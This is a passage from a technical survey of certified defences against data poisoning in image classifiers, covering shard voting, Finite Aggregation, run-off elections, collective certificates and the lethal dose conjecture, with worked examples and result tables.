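The only improvement from the theorem is small. On MNIST 1/7 with k = 10, certified accuracy reached zero at 868 changes for binomial selection, 857 for sampling with replacement and 855 for sampling without replacement. In almost all the other experiments, the three schemes gave nearly identical results. The point where certified accuracy reaches zero depends only on the few inputs with the most one-sided votes, so it is a poor guide to how many predictions survive a moderate attack.

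Binomial selection left some models with very few training images. Chen and colleagues report that more than 994 of the 1,000 subsamples had more than three images, and that the models trained on these were over 80% accurate. The models trained on the smaller subsamples may explain why the scheme stopped at 868, when a unanimous vote would have allowed about 881.

These radii are not directly comparable with those of Jia and colleagues. Chen and colleagues state a confidence level of 0.999 and say they divide the error allowance between the bounds for p_A and p_B, but they do not mention a correction for the number of test images. Their results suggest that they made none, because with the full correction for 2,163 images and two classes, even a unanimous vote under sampling with replacement would have a radius of 834, well below 857. Without that correction, each certificate has up to a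 0.001 probability of being wrong, so about ten could be wrong in a test set of 10,000 images.

Chen and colleagues also balance the classes, which needs no new assumption about the attacker. A random sample of ten MNIST digits contains on average six or seven of the ten classes, some of them several times. A model trained on such a sample tends to predict whichever digit it saw most often. That digit differs from model to model, so the votes are spread over more classes and the margins shrink. To counter this, they show the network the rarer classes in its subsample more often during training, though this cannot make up for classes that are missing from the subsample. The certificate remains valid as long as the class weights depend only on the subsample.

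### Using data known to be clean

Sometimes a defender knows that part of the training set is safe, perhaps because trusted staff collected it. Chen and colleagues add this clean part to the training data of every base model and draw random subsamples only from the rest. A base model might then learn from ten suspect images and several hundred trusted ones. The suspect images are no more likely to include poison than before, so the models become more accurate with almost no loss of radius. In all their experiments, adding more clean data raised certified accuracy at every budget, and the gain was largest when k was small.

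The proof still works because the trusted images are the same before and after the attack, so they count as part of the training method. But a single poisoned image among them would enter the training data of every model, and under the worst-case assumption about votes, the attacker would then control every vote. Chen and colleagues consider known-clean examples a more practical assumption than a good pre-trained network, which is often unavailable. That seems right for a few hundred examples that people can check by hand, but less convincing for larger sets, where checking takes much more work and clean-label poison may look normal to the checker.

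They also consider a stronger assumption, that the attacker can poison only certain classes. In their MNIST experiment, the digits 0 to 8 were clean and only the 9s were suspect. They split the task into two phases. First, the base models vote on whether an image shows a 9 or another digit. If it is another digit, a single network trained only on clean data then decides which one, with no vote needed because the attacker cannot affect that network.

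This increases the margins because the base models no longer have to agree on whether an image is a 3 or an 8, only that it is not a 9. With k = 10, the first-phase models were more than 95% accurate, and the second network was up to 99.1% accurate on the nine clean digits. The two-phase classifier had a higher certified accuracy than the training method of Jia and colleagues at every budget tested. The improvement depends on knowing which classes are safe, which a defender will rarely know. For example, an attacker who writes a 9 and labels it "4" has poisoned a class that the defender trusts.

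Later in 2020, Jia, Liu and colleagues reported better certified results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 than the leading voting defences of the time, without training any base models (*Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*). A nearest-neighbour classifier finds the training examples most similar to the input and lets them vote with their labels. One modified example can replace at most one of a fixed number of neighbours, so the vote itself limits the attacker's influence. The method only works well when similar inputs tend to have the same label, and Chen and colleagues objected in 2022 that this may not be true of some tasks.

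## Splitting the data into fixed, separate shards

With random subsamples, the defender can only estimate the full vote, and an attacker who learned which subsamples the defender drew could poison the examples that appear in the most subsamples. Levine and Feizi's Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) avoids both problems by using each training example exactly once. A fixed rule divides the training set into S separate shards, and the defender trains one base model on each. The full vote consists of these S models' votes, so the defender can count it exactly.

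### How an example gets its shard

The rule is a hash function, which converts an example into a whole number. Dividing that number by S leaves a remainder, which is the example's shard number. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values. With 50 shards, an image whose pixel values add up to 31,207 goes into shard 7.

The hash must depend only on the example itself. Suppose the defender instead assigned examples in file order, the first to shard 1, the second to shard 2 and so on. An attacker who inserted one record at the top of the file would push every later example into the next shard and change every base model. With a hash, inserting or deleting an example changes only one shard. Modifying an example can change two, because the altered version may belong in a different shard. An attacker can calculate the hash and choose which shard each poisoned example goes to, but the proof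 still holds.

The examples don't have to be independent of one another. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the method to graphs, where one node's data may depend on another's. The proof still holds as long as no object's shard depends on the value of any other object the attacker could poison.

### Half the vote margin

Suppose a mail program sorts messages into three folders, using 20 shards. For a shop's newsletter, 10 base models vote for "promotions", 6 for "spam" and 4 for "personal". A competitor inserts training examples to get the newsletter sent to spam. Each inserted example changes one shard and, in the worst case, moves that shard's model from "promotions" to "spam". The vote between those two folders then becomes 9 to 7 after one insertion, 8 to 8 after two and 7 to 9 after three.

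The radius therefore depends on the tie-breaking rule. Levine and Feizi put the labels in a fixed order and choose the earlier one in a tie. If "promotions" comes before "spam", the newsletter keeps its label after two insertions and the radius is 2. If "spam" comes first, the radius is 1.

In general, let v_A be the number of votes for the winner A and v_B the number for another label B. After r insertions or deletions, at most r models have changed their votes, so A has at least v_A − r votes and B has at most v_B + r. A still wins if

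v_A − r ≥ v_B + r + t,

where t is 1 if B comes before A in the order and 0 if it comes after. Solving for r gives

R = (v_A − v_B − t) / 2, rounded down,

and the certified radius is the smallest value of R for any label B. The radius counts the symmetric difference, so a modified example uses up two changes.

### Why training has to be repeatable

The proof requires that retraining on an unchanged shard produce the same vote. Neural networks usually start from random weights and process their training examples in random order, so two training runs on the same data can produce models that disagree about a borderline email. After one example is inserted, votes could therefore also change in shards that don't contain it.

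Levine and Feizi fix the random seed at the start of each training run, using the shard's number as the seed. They also sort the examples in each shard before training, so the order of the original file has no effect. Using one seed for all the shards would be just as valid. Separate seeds slightly improved accuracy in most of their experiments, but the median radius went up in some and down in others.

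A base model also must not use anything computed from suspect data outside its own shard. Levine and Feizi found a small leak of this kind in a training method they had adopted, which rescaled images with constants calculated from the entire training set even when the network was supposed to learn from only a small part of it. A single poisoned image could have altered those constants and, through them, every model. Levine and Feizi therefore calculated the constants separately for each shard.

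### Label flips, when the inputs are safe

A defender who knows that the attacker can only flip labels can trust the inputs. Levine and Feizi's semi-supervised version (SS-DPA) therefore sorts the training images by their pixel values and deals them out to the shards in turn, which makes the shards equal in size. This would be unsafe if the attacker could insert images, but flipping labels doesn't change the order. SS-DPA also trains every base model on all the images, but gives each model only the labels in its own shard.

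Training every model on all the images would take a long time, so Levine and Feizi train one network on the unlabelled images to extract useful features, then share it among the shards. On CIFAR-10 with 250 shards, this raised the average accuracy of the base models from 35% to 86%. Each flipped label affects only one shard, so the radius formula stays the same but counts flipped labels.

The table gives the median radius, the largest budget at which certified accuracy is at least 50%. The traffic sign images come from GTSRB, a German benchmark with 43 classes and 39,209 training images.

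| Dataset | Shards | DPA: insertions or deletions | DPA: accuracy without poison | SS-DPA: label flips | SS-DPA: accuracy without poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% | 485 | 95.6% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% | 645 | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 70.2% | 25 | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.7% | 124 | 90.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | none | 44.5% | 392 | 89.0% |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 20 | 89.2% | 25 | 97.1% |
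| Traffic signs | 100 | 4 | 55.9% | 50 | 96.8% |

With more shards, the attacker has to change more votes, but the base models are less accurate. On MNIST, the extra votes outweighed the lost accuracy. Splitting CIFAR-10 into 250 shards left each model only 200 photographs to train on, and the median radius of ordinary DPA fell. Its best result on CIFAR-10 guaranteed robustness to only nine insertions into a training set of 50,000.

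The guarantees are much stronger when the inputs can be trusted and only the labels may be poisoned. In an extreme case, Levine and Feizi gave each shard a single label from MNIST 1/7. The unlabelled images already fall into two clusters, so the labels are needed only to identify which cluster contains the 1s. The certified accuracy was 95.5% with 5,952 flipped labels, almost 46% of the training set.

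The radius for label flips can also grow if the defender analyses the base models themselves. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, calculate how many flips it takes to change each model's vote to each other label. They then find the combination of vote changes that alters the result with the fewest flips. With ten shards, the ordinary certificate cannot exceed five flips, because it assumes that one flip is enough to change a vote. If each vote actually takes 40 flips to change, the true radius is far larger.

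This calculation is feasible for very wide neural networks, which behave like simpler models whose predictions are weighted sums of the training labels. On CIFAR-10, it gave a median of 219 flips with 10 shards and 173 with 1,000. Mohgaonkar and colleagues conclude that strong guarantees do not require heavy partitioning. That may be true of the strongly regularised models in this experiment, but Levine and Feizi's median of 392 flips with 1,000 shards is larger. It also covers all the test images, whereas Mohgaonkar and colleagues leave out those the model misclassifies.

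A single wide model trained without shards still had some certified predictions at 1,000 label flips, twice the limit for a vote among 1,000 shards. These certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks and cover only label-flipping attacks.

### Shards compared with random subsamples

To compare the two approaches fairly, let the number of shards be S = n/k, so that each base model trains on about the same number of examples under both. A unanimous vote is safe until poison reaches half the models. With shards, the attacker can put each inserted example in a different shard, so reaching half the models takes about S/2 insertions, or 0.5n/k.

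In the full vote over random subsamples, the attacker can't spread the poison as efficiently as with shards, because some subsamples contain two or more poisoned examples and the extra ones add nothing. After r insertions, the share of clean subsamples is (n/(n + r))^k, or roughly e^(−rk/n). This falls to one half when rk/n reaches about 0.69, so the ceiling is about 0.69n/k. For n = 60,000 and k = 50, the ceilings are 600 insertions with shards and 837 with random subsamples.

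Such overlaps are rare when poison reaches only a small share of the models. Levine and Feizi calculate that, with 50 labels per model, 200 flipped labels would reach 16.7% of the models if the shards are fixed and 15.4% if the subsets are random. They conclude that fixing the shards has only a small disadvantage.

When the vote is divided, however, random subsamples have another advantage against insertions. An attacker facing shards can target the models that voted for A, whereas in the full random vote the poison also enters some subsamples whose models would have voted for B anyway. The next table shows the radius when A has 70% of the vote and B has 20%. Its second row assumes 1,000 models and the error allowance of 10^-8 per bound that Jia and colleagues used on MNIST, which reduces the margin from 0.5 to about 0.34.

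| Defence (n = 60,000, k = 50) | Insertions only | Modifications only |
|---|---|---|
| Random subsamples, full vote | 488 | 344 |
| Random subsamples, 1,000 models | about 350 | about 220 |
| 1,200 shards | 300 | 150 |

Random subsamples do better in both columns of the table, but Levine and Feizi report larger median certificates than Jia and colleagues on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. One reason is that Jia and colleagues' main results are for modifications, while Levine and Feizi's are for insertions or deletions. The equivalent comparison in the table is between 300 for shards and about 220 for random subsamples. Without the sampling error, the second figure would have been 344.

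The papers also used different networks and subsample sizes, and a median depends on how often the models actually agree. With 3,000 shards on MNIST, the ceiling for a unanimous vote was 1,500, but the median was 509 because the average base model was right only half the time.

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) compare the published results on CIFAR-10 in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*. DPA had a certified accuracy of over 46% at a budget of 10 and about 34% at 20, against less than 40% and less than 25% for random selection. But the first DPA figure comes from a classifier with 50 shards and the second from one with 250. The 50-shard classifier reached only 19% at a budget of 20. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the random methods cover a somewhat more general attacker.

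Their practical argument for shards is stronger. With random subsamples, the error allowance covers a fixed number of test inputs, but an online service may have to classify new ones indefinitely. Certificates from shards need no error allowance, so they can cover any number of inputs.

### Finite Aggregation: sharing each example among several models

DPA assumes that every poisoned example changes a vote that was for A. Wang and colleagues make this less likely by giving each example to several models, which may not all have voted the same way. Their method, Finite Aggregation, first splits the training set into S × d small parts. A second fixed rule then assigns each part to d of the S × d models, and each model receives d parts. As in DPA, each model trains on about 1/S of the data and each example reaches 1/S of the models.

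The defender can now work out how far poisoning each part could reduce A's lead over B. Switching a model's vote from A to B reduces the lead by two votes, and switching it from a third label to B reduces it by one. If the model already voted for B, poisoning its part can't reduce the lead. The defender adds up the r largest reductions and certifies the prediction if A would still be ahead or would win a tie.

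Suppose the mail program uses S = 20 and d = 16. It now has 320 models, which vote 160, 96 and 64 for the three folders, the same proportions as before, so "promotions" leads by 64 votes for the newsletter. If all 16 models that share a part had voted for "promotions", one poisoned example could remove 32 votes from the lead, and the radius would be 2, as with DPA. If they had voted in the same proportions as the rest, one example could remove only about 19 votes, and the radius would be 3. In practice, votes vary from part to part and the attacker will choose the worst parts, so the benefit is usually between these two cases.

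When d is small, several parts will often have models that all voted for A. On CIFAR-10 with S = 50, only 1.5% of test images gained a larger radius at d = 5, compared with 38% at d = 32. The radius for those images grew by an average of 1.2 changes. At d = 32, certified accuracy at a budget of 10 rose from 46.4% to 50.3%, while accuracy without poison hardly changed. At a budget of 20, close to the ceiling of 25, the gain was only 0.6 percentage points. A prediction survives that budget only if the vote is nearly unanimous, so almost every model the attacker corrupts will have voted for A.

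The method requires d times as much training. As d grows, it approaches binomial selection, the random scheme from the 2020 framework of Chen and colleagues. Wang and colleagues' certificate for that limit uses the votes of the models that share each example, whereas the earlier certificate uses only the overall vote shares.

### Run-Off Election: using the votes for losing labels

Four of the mail program's original 20 models voted for "personal", and DPA makes no further use of them. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) gives them a second vote. In a run-off between the two most popular labels, every model votes for whichever it scored higher. This requires no additional training, because a classifier calculates a score for every label before it chooses one.

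If three of the four "personal" models scored "promotions" above "spam", the newsletter wins the run-off by 13 votes to 7. Reversing that result takes four changes, compared with three under the original count. But a two-round election also gives the attacker new routes, and the certificate has to cover them all:

- The attacker can knock "promotions" out in the first round by lifting both other folders above it. This also takes four changes, which would leave the votes at 6, 7 and 7.
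- The attacker can move votes from "spam" to "personal", so that "personal" reaches the run-off, and then make it beat "promotions" there. Reaching the run-off takes two changes. If the six "spam" models are evenly divided between the other two folders, "promotions" would lead this run-off by 13 to 7 as well, and the attacker would need four changes in total.

The smallest successful attack takes four changes, so the radius is 3 instead of 2. In general, the defender calculates how many changes each route takes for every possible rival and uses the lowest number. For shards, the defender finds the number needed to lift two labels above A with a short recursive calculation, because the attacker must choose at each step which of the two labels gets the captured vote.

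The run-off can be added to DPA or to Finite Aggregation. The table shows the largest gains in certified accuracy, in percentage points, across the budgets tested in the papers.

| Change | Extra training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA to Finite Aggregation | up to 32 times | 3.05 | 3.87 | 4.77 |
| DPA to DPA with run-off | none | 4.73 | 3.14 | 3.18 |
| Finite Aggregation to Finite Aggregation with run-off | none | 4.79 | 4.73 | 3.54 |

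The run-off achieves a similar gain to Finite Aggregation with far less computation. On CIFAR-10 with S = 250, training the models for DPA with a run-off took about 3 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 47 hours for Finite Aggregation with d = 16. The run-off helps most at large budgets, but can slightly reduce certified accuracy at small ones because models that are unreliable on an image now affect the result. Ghitu and Wicker have since applied the run-off to choosing tokens in generated text.

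Rezaei and colleagues also report an improvement of 27 percentage points over Finite Aggregation, but little of this comes from the run-off. They trained 32 networks on each shard with different random seeds and averaged their scores, which makes each vote more reliable. Adding a run-off to averaged models gained at most 3.7 points on CIFAR-10.

The 27-point figure is also inconsistent with the other results. It comes from CIFAR-10 with 50 shards and a budget of 20, where increasing the number of networks per shard from 16 to 32 raised certified accuracy from 27.5% to 47.6%. On traffic signs with 50 shards and a budget of 22, the same change raised it only from 49.3% to 49.6%. Nothing in the method explains such a large difference, so the figure needs replication.

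### Hash bagging: choosing the number of models freely

In DPA, the number of shards determines how much data each model gets. Hash bagging, from the 2022 paper by Chen and colleagues, lets the defender choose the two separately. It splits the whole training set several times, each time with a different hash function, and trains models on the resulting shards. Each example lies in only one shard of each split, so an inserted or deleted example can affect at most one model per split.

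This gives a much stronger certificate than a finished set of random subsamples. On the banking data, with 20 models each trained on about 5% of the records, individual certificates covered 9,599 of 10,000 predictions against one insertion or deletion and 9,009 against two. With random subsamples, they covered 3,917 against one and none against two.

But 20 shards of 5% make up one complete split, which is DPA. Chen and colleagues also varied the number of models on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, while keeping the size of each model's training set fixed. They certified the most predictions with one complete split and slightly fewer when they added more models, because each inserted example could then affect more than one model. Hash bagging gives the defender more freedom than DPA, but these results don't show that it gives a larger guarantee.

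### Certifying a whole batch

Certified accuracy treats each test input as if the attacker could poison the training set afresh for it. Chen and colleagues' collective certificate asks how many predictions in a batch a single poisoned training set could change. Suppose five base models classify three emails, and all three go to spam by three votes to two:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
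|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email 1 | spam | spam | spam | legitimate | legitimate |
| Email 2 | legitimate | legitimate | spam | spam | spam |
| Email 3 | spam | spam | legitimate | spam | legitimate |

Each email has a radius of zero, because capturing one of its three "spam" votes changes the result. The defender therefore can't certify any individual email against one insertion. But no model voted "spam" on all three emails, so at least one of the three predictions must survive a single insertion. For instance, capturing model 3 changes the predictions for emails 1 and 2 but leaves email 3 in the spam folder.

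To calculate this for any batch, let a_i be 1 if the attacker captures model i and 0 otherwise. With a single split, a budget of r limits the attacker to

a_1 + a_2 + … + a_S ≤ r,

where each modified example uses up two changes. For a given choice of captured models, the worst case for a prediction A on input x leaves it with

v_A(x) − (captured models that voted for A),

while a rival B can have as many as

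v_B(x) + (captured models that did not vote for B).

The prediction breaks if a rival overtakes A or wins a tie. The defender searches for the set of captured models that breaks the most predictions, and subtracts that number of predictions from the batch size. With several splits, the budget r applies to each split separately. The result is exact for an attacker who can capture any r models in each split and control all their votes.

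The search is a binary integer linear programme, which can take exponentially long to solve. Chen and colleagues keep it manageable by dividing the test set into smaller groups, finding the worst attack on each, and adding up the losses. The total can only overstate the damage, because this method lets the attacker use a different poisoned training set for each group. With one input per group, the method gives the same count as the individual certificates.

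On CIFAR-10 with 50 shards and a budget of five, individual certificates guaranteed that 7,268 of 10,000 predictions would stay the same. The collective certificate raised this to 7,428 when the solver worked on the whole test set at once, and to 7,854 when it worked on smaller groups. Smaller groups gave a higher count because the solver could not find the exact answer for all 10,000 images in the time allowed. On the electricity data, with 20 models and a budget of one, the collective certificate reduced the number of predictions that the attacker might change from 142 to 85.

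These figures include all unchanged predictions, correct or not. Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison for correct predictions at a budget of one and found smaller differences. For DPA with 50 shards on CIFAR-10, the guaranteed accuracy rose from 67.9% to 68.8%, and on MNIST it did not change.

A collective certificate guarantees how many predictions in the batch will stay unchanged, but not which ones. One of the three emails is guaranteed to stay in its folder, but an attacker who cares only about email 2 can still change its prediction with one insertion. The guarantee also applies only to the batch the defender analysed. For systems that classify a few inputs at a time, Chen and colleagues suggest using all past predictions as the batch, but that certificate would not cover the next email to arrive.

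## How much poisoning a voting defence can withstand

On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi's best median radius was only nine insertions or deletions. A better defence might tolerate far more, or nine might be close to the limit for the task. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that if the most data-efficient learner needs m clean examples to predict an input correctly, no defence trained on n examples can tolerate more than about n/m poisoned ones.

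The limit would be around n/m poisoned examples, because a random sample of m of the n training examples would then contain one poisoned example on average. With 60,000 examples and m = 50, that is around 1,200. Collecting more data raises this number, but the attacker still has to poison about 1/m of the data.

### The precise statement

The conjecture concerns one input x₀ whose most likely label is y₀. Here m is the smallest number of clean examples from which some plausible learner predicts y₀ with at least a fixed probability, such as 0.9. The conjecture is that, for any plausible learner and any training set size n, an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data can reduce the probability of predicting y₀ to 1/c, which is no better than guessing among the c labels. The attack needs at most a constant times n/m insertions and deletions on average, and a modified example counts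 as two changes.

In the simplest cases, a learner is plausible if swapping two labels throughout the training data also swaps them in its predictions. Requiring plausibility excludes learners that ignore their training data, such as one that always answers "negative" and is therefore right about some inputs without seeing any examples.

The lethal dose, which is the amount of poison needed to get an input misclassified, varies between inputs. A handwritten 1 is usually easier to learn than an 8, so it should have a higher lethal dose. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that a defender can get one figure for a whole task by averaging the doses or taking the smallest.

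### Where the proofs hold, and where they fall short

Wang and colleagues prove the scaling for two simple tasks. In one, the learner can sort the examples into c groups but does not know each group's label, so it needs on the order of c labelled examples. The attacker picks a label that the learner would rarely give to x₀ and swaps it with y₀ throughout the training set. The learner then predicts y₀ for x₀ just as rarely. The swap changes the labels of two groups, or about 2n/c examples.

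In the other task the labels follow no pattern, so the learner can only memorise them. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common inputs and ten labels. The learner needs about 2,200 examples to have a 90% chance of labelling a given input correctly. In a training set of 60,000, each input appears about 60 times, and an attacker who deletes all 60 copies of an input forces the learner to guess its label. Here n/m is about 27, so the constant factor is about 2.2.

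For other tasks, Wang and colleagues offer a more general argument about two data distributions that call for different predictions on x₀. Let δ be their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. A learner needs at least about 1/δ examples to tell the distributions apart. An attacker can make data from one look exactly like data from the other by replacing a share δ of the examples, so the harder the distributions are to tell apart, the smaller the share the attacker has to replace.

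They apply this to classes that form round Gaussian clouds, where the attacker shifts the second-nearest cloud towards x₀ until it becomes the nearest. They present the result as another confirmation of the conjecture, but it shows only that a learner needs *at least* about 1/δ examples, whereas the conjecture requires that about 1/δ be *enough*. When two Gaussian clouds overlap heavily, telling them apart takes about 1/δ² examples.

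For example, suppose the training set contains 60,000 nearly identical newsletters, and users marked 55% of them as spam. The best a learner can do is follow the majority, and it needs about 160 newsletters to answer "spam" with 90% probability, so n/m is about 370. But spam leads by 33,000 to 27,000 in the full set, so producing a tie takes 6,000 insertions or deletions.

If users marked only 51% as spam, m would rise to about 4,100 and n/m would fall to about 15, but a tie would still take 1,200 changes. The true dose would then be 80 times n/m, compared with 16 times in the first case, and the ratio keeps growing as the labels get noisier. No single constant covers every case, so the conjecture cannot hold as stated for very noisy labels.

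Learning theory supports a form of the n/m scaling for the average error over all inputs. In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) study an attacker who knows the test input and can replace a share η of the training examples. They assume that some rule in a known class labels everything correctly, and they measure the complexity of the class by its VC dimension, d, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. The lowest error that any learner can guarantee is then proportional to dη. Without an attack, the error after m examples is about d/m, so it again takes about n/m poisoned examples to force the same error.

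*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that a perfect rule exists. The lowest achievable excess error over the best rule in the class is then about √(dη), ignoring logarithmic factors. The corresponding figure for clean data is √(d/m), which again leads to n/m. Hanneke and colleagues showed that an attacker can force any deterministic learner to at least double the best rule's error on some task, so the learner has to make random choices to achieve the √(dη) excess error. The guarantee holds even if the attacker can see those choices.

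These theorems describe the hardest data distribution for each class of rules. Easier distributions can tolerate more poison, as the newsletters do.

### What the conjecture means for shards

If the conjecture is true, shard voting is optimal up to a constant factor. With k examples in each shard there are n/k shards, and the certified radius is about

(p_A − p_B) × n / (2k).

If each shard holds m examples and the vote margin is 0.8, the radius is 0.4 × n/m, a fixed fraction of the most that any defence could tolerate. Finite Aggregation scales the same way. The constant factor still leaves a lot of room for improvement in practice, and Finite Aggregation and run-off elections improve only that factor.

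The best shard size may also be smaller than m. In the newsletter example with 55% spam, about 370 shards of 160 messages give a radius of roughly 150. Using 60,000 shards of one message each raises the radius to 3,000, even though each base model is right only 55% of the time. Levine and Feizi's MNIST results with 1,200 and 3,000 shards show the same effect to a lesser degree.

A defender can withstand more poisoning by using learners that need less data. Wang and colleagues tested this with AutoAugment, a set of ready-made recipes for distorting training images so that a network sees more variety. The base models reached about the same accuracy with half as much data on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third as much on traffic signs. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of shards to match, the defence tolerated about twice as many poisoned examples on CIFAR-10 and more than three times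 as many on traffic signs, at similar certified accuracy.

They attribute these gains to the distortions alone, but they also changed the learning rate and batch size, and trained for 600 or 1,000 passes through the data, compared with 200 for the baseline. Some of the improvement may therefore come from longer training. One of the two recipes used on CIFAR-10 was designed for that dataset. In a real system, tuning a recipe on the suspect data would give the attacker a way to influence every base model. The other recipe came from ImageNet and worked about as well, so the gain does not depend on tuning the recipe to CIFAR-10.

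The conjecture also implies that any defence much stronger than shard voting must contain a more data-efficient learner. Wang and colleagues looked for one in the nearest-neighbour defence of Jia, Liu and colleagues, which tolerated far more poison than shard voting when low accuracy was acceptable. That defence compares images using hand-designed features that describe the directions of their edges. When Wang and colleagues gave the same features to a nearest-neighbour learner in each shard, shard voting became about as robust, so the advantage had come from the features.

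### The cost in accuracy

Small training sets are a serious problem when the task is difficult. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested shard voting on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, with the images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. In the table, top-100 accuracy is the share of test images whose correct class is among the system's top 100 predictions. The last column gives the radius for a unanimous vote, counting a modified image as two changes.

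| Shards | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of one base model | Top-100 accuracy of the vote | Training time (hours) | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no defence) | 52.5% | 52.5% | 97.0% | 5.3 | none |
| 3 | 35.9% | 32.9% | 92.7% | 3.7 | 1 |
| 4 | 32.1% | 24.0% | 92.0% | 3.3 | 2 |
| 7 | 26.0% | 18.6% | 88.7% | 3.0 | 3 |
| 9 | 23.6% | 15.4% | 86.9% | 2.9 | 4 |
| 16 | 18.3% | 10.9% | 83.2% | 2.9 | 8 |

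Splitting the training set into sixteen shards reduces accuracy by almost two thirds and can guarantee a prediction against at most eight changes to a set of more than a million images. The loss is much smaller for top-100 accuracy, which Wang and Feizi use as a proxy for performance on an easier task with broader categories.

Training took less computation because the base models were also smaller. The computation in most networks grows with the square of the width of their layers, so the width was divided by the square root of the number of shards. The narrower networks explain little of the lost accuracy. A single network of half the usual width, trained on all the images, was still 50.7% accurate, while a vote among four networks of that width, each trained on a quarter of the images, was 32.1% accurate.

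Prediction became slower because every base model has to process every input. Classifying 50,000 images took about 15 seconds with one model and 78 to 119 seconds with 16, depending on how many images the processor handled at once. The narrower networks should in theory have cancelled out the extra work, but they were too narrow to give the full reduction in computing time.

The vote was only three to eight percentage points more accurate than a single base model, so Wang and Feizi suggest choosing the number of shards by testing how much data one model needs. The defender trains a model on smaller and smaller parts of the data until its accuracy drops below an acceptable level, then divides the size of the dataset by the smallest number of examples that gave acceptable accuracy. The result, which they call the data-to-complexity ratio, is a practical estimate of n/m. With twice as much data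 of the same kind, the defender can use twice as many shards at the same accuracy, which doubles the largest possible radius.

### How much poison it takes in practice

Wang and Feizi also attacked their models with backdoors. They pasted a black square on some training images, changed those images' labels to a target class, and counted how often the models assigned test images with the square to that class. With a large square on 32 training images, the attack succeeded 70% of the time against a single model and 23% against 16 shards. With a one-pixel trigger and 1,281 poisoned images, the success rate was 67% against a single model and 0.35% against 16 shards.

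Both attacks went well beyond the largest possible radius of eight. Evidently, one poisoned image is often not enough to change a base model's vote. Splitting the data leaves the percentage of poisoned images in each shard about the same but reduces their number. The base model may then memorise those few images without learning to respond to the trigger in new ones. Wang and Feizi call this "poisoning overfitting".

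The protection disappeared when the attacker used more poison. With 384 poisoned images and the large square, the attack succeeded against 16 shards more than 97% of the time. An attacker might also need less poison with a trigger that models can learn from fewer examples, so these results do not guarantee protection.

### Counting the flips each model survives

EnsembleCert, which Mohgaonkar and colleagues presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, is their method of counting the label flips behind each change of vote. It can prove some of this extra robustness when the attacker can only flip labels. Suppose five base models sort a newsletter into one of three folders, and "promotions" wins ties:

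| Model | Current vote | Flips to change it to "spam" | Flips to change it to "personal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | promotions | 40 | 10 |
| 2 | promotions | 25 | 12 |
| 3 | promotions | 60 | 50 |
| 4 | promotions | 30 | 45 |
| 5 | spam | – | 35 |

The ordinary certificate gives a radius of 1, because changing two votes from "promotions" to "spam" would reverse the result. That takes at least 55 flips, in the data of models 2 and 4. But the attacker needs only 52 flips to move model 4 to "spam" and models 1 and 2 to "personal", which leaves "promotions" with one vote and the other folders with two each. No combination takes fewer flips, so the radius is 51 flips.

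Checking every combination would take exponential time. Mohgaonkar and colleagues prove that the defender only needs to find the smallest number of flips that lets each rival label overtake the current winner. If a third label wins as a result, the prediction has still changed. For each rival, the defender chooses at most one change of vote per model so that the lead disappears with the fewest flips in total. This is a version of the knapsack problem, and with c labels and S shards the time needed grows as c × S². If every change of vote takes one flip, the answer is the ordinary radius.

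### Finding the cost of a vote

The defender still has to find the costs, which is difficult for ordinary neural networks. Mohgaonkar and colleagues' second method, ScaLabelCert, finds them for extremely wide networks. As a network's layers become infinitely wide, training it becomes equivalent to a kernel method, which predicts by comparing the test input with every training example. The similarity Q_i between the test input and example i depends on how much training on one would change the network's output for the other.

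With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and a type of training equivalent to a support vector machine, the prediction is the sign of

α₁y₁Q₁ + α₂y₂Q₂ + … + α_n y_n Q_n,

where y_i is the label of example i and α_i is its weight, a number between 0 and a cap C. Normally, flipping one label can change all the weights, which makes the worst attack hard to find. Mohgaonkar and colleagues prove that if C is small enough, every weight equals C whatever the labels are. To check this, the defender adds up the absolute similarities between each training example and the whole training set. The cap must be no larger than 1 divided by the largest of these sums.

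The prediction then becomes a weighted vote of the training labels. Suppose seven examples contribute 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, −1 and −2, for a total of 12. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its contribution. Flipping the largest reduces the total to 2, and then flipping the next largest reduces it to −6, so two flips change the prediction and the radius is 1. The best attack always flips the labels with the largest contributions first, so the defender can find the radius by sorting the contributions, which takes time proportional to n log n for n examples.

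For a single model with more than two classes, the defender repeats a similar calculation for each rival class, and the result is still exact. EnsembleCert depends on how much poisoning it takes to force each model to vote for one particular label, which is much harder to compute exactly. Mohgaonkar and colleagues therefore use a lower bound, which keeps the certificate valid. They also computed an upper bound, and the two bounds were almost equal in their experiments.

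On CIFAR-10, certifying one image took about 5 seconds on average with 50 shards and just under two minutes with 500.

### A few robust shards or many fragile ones

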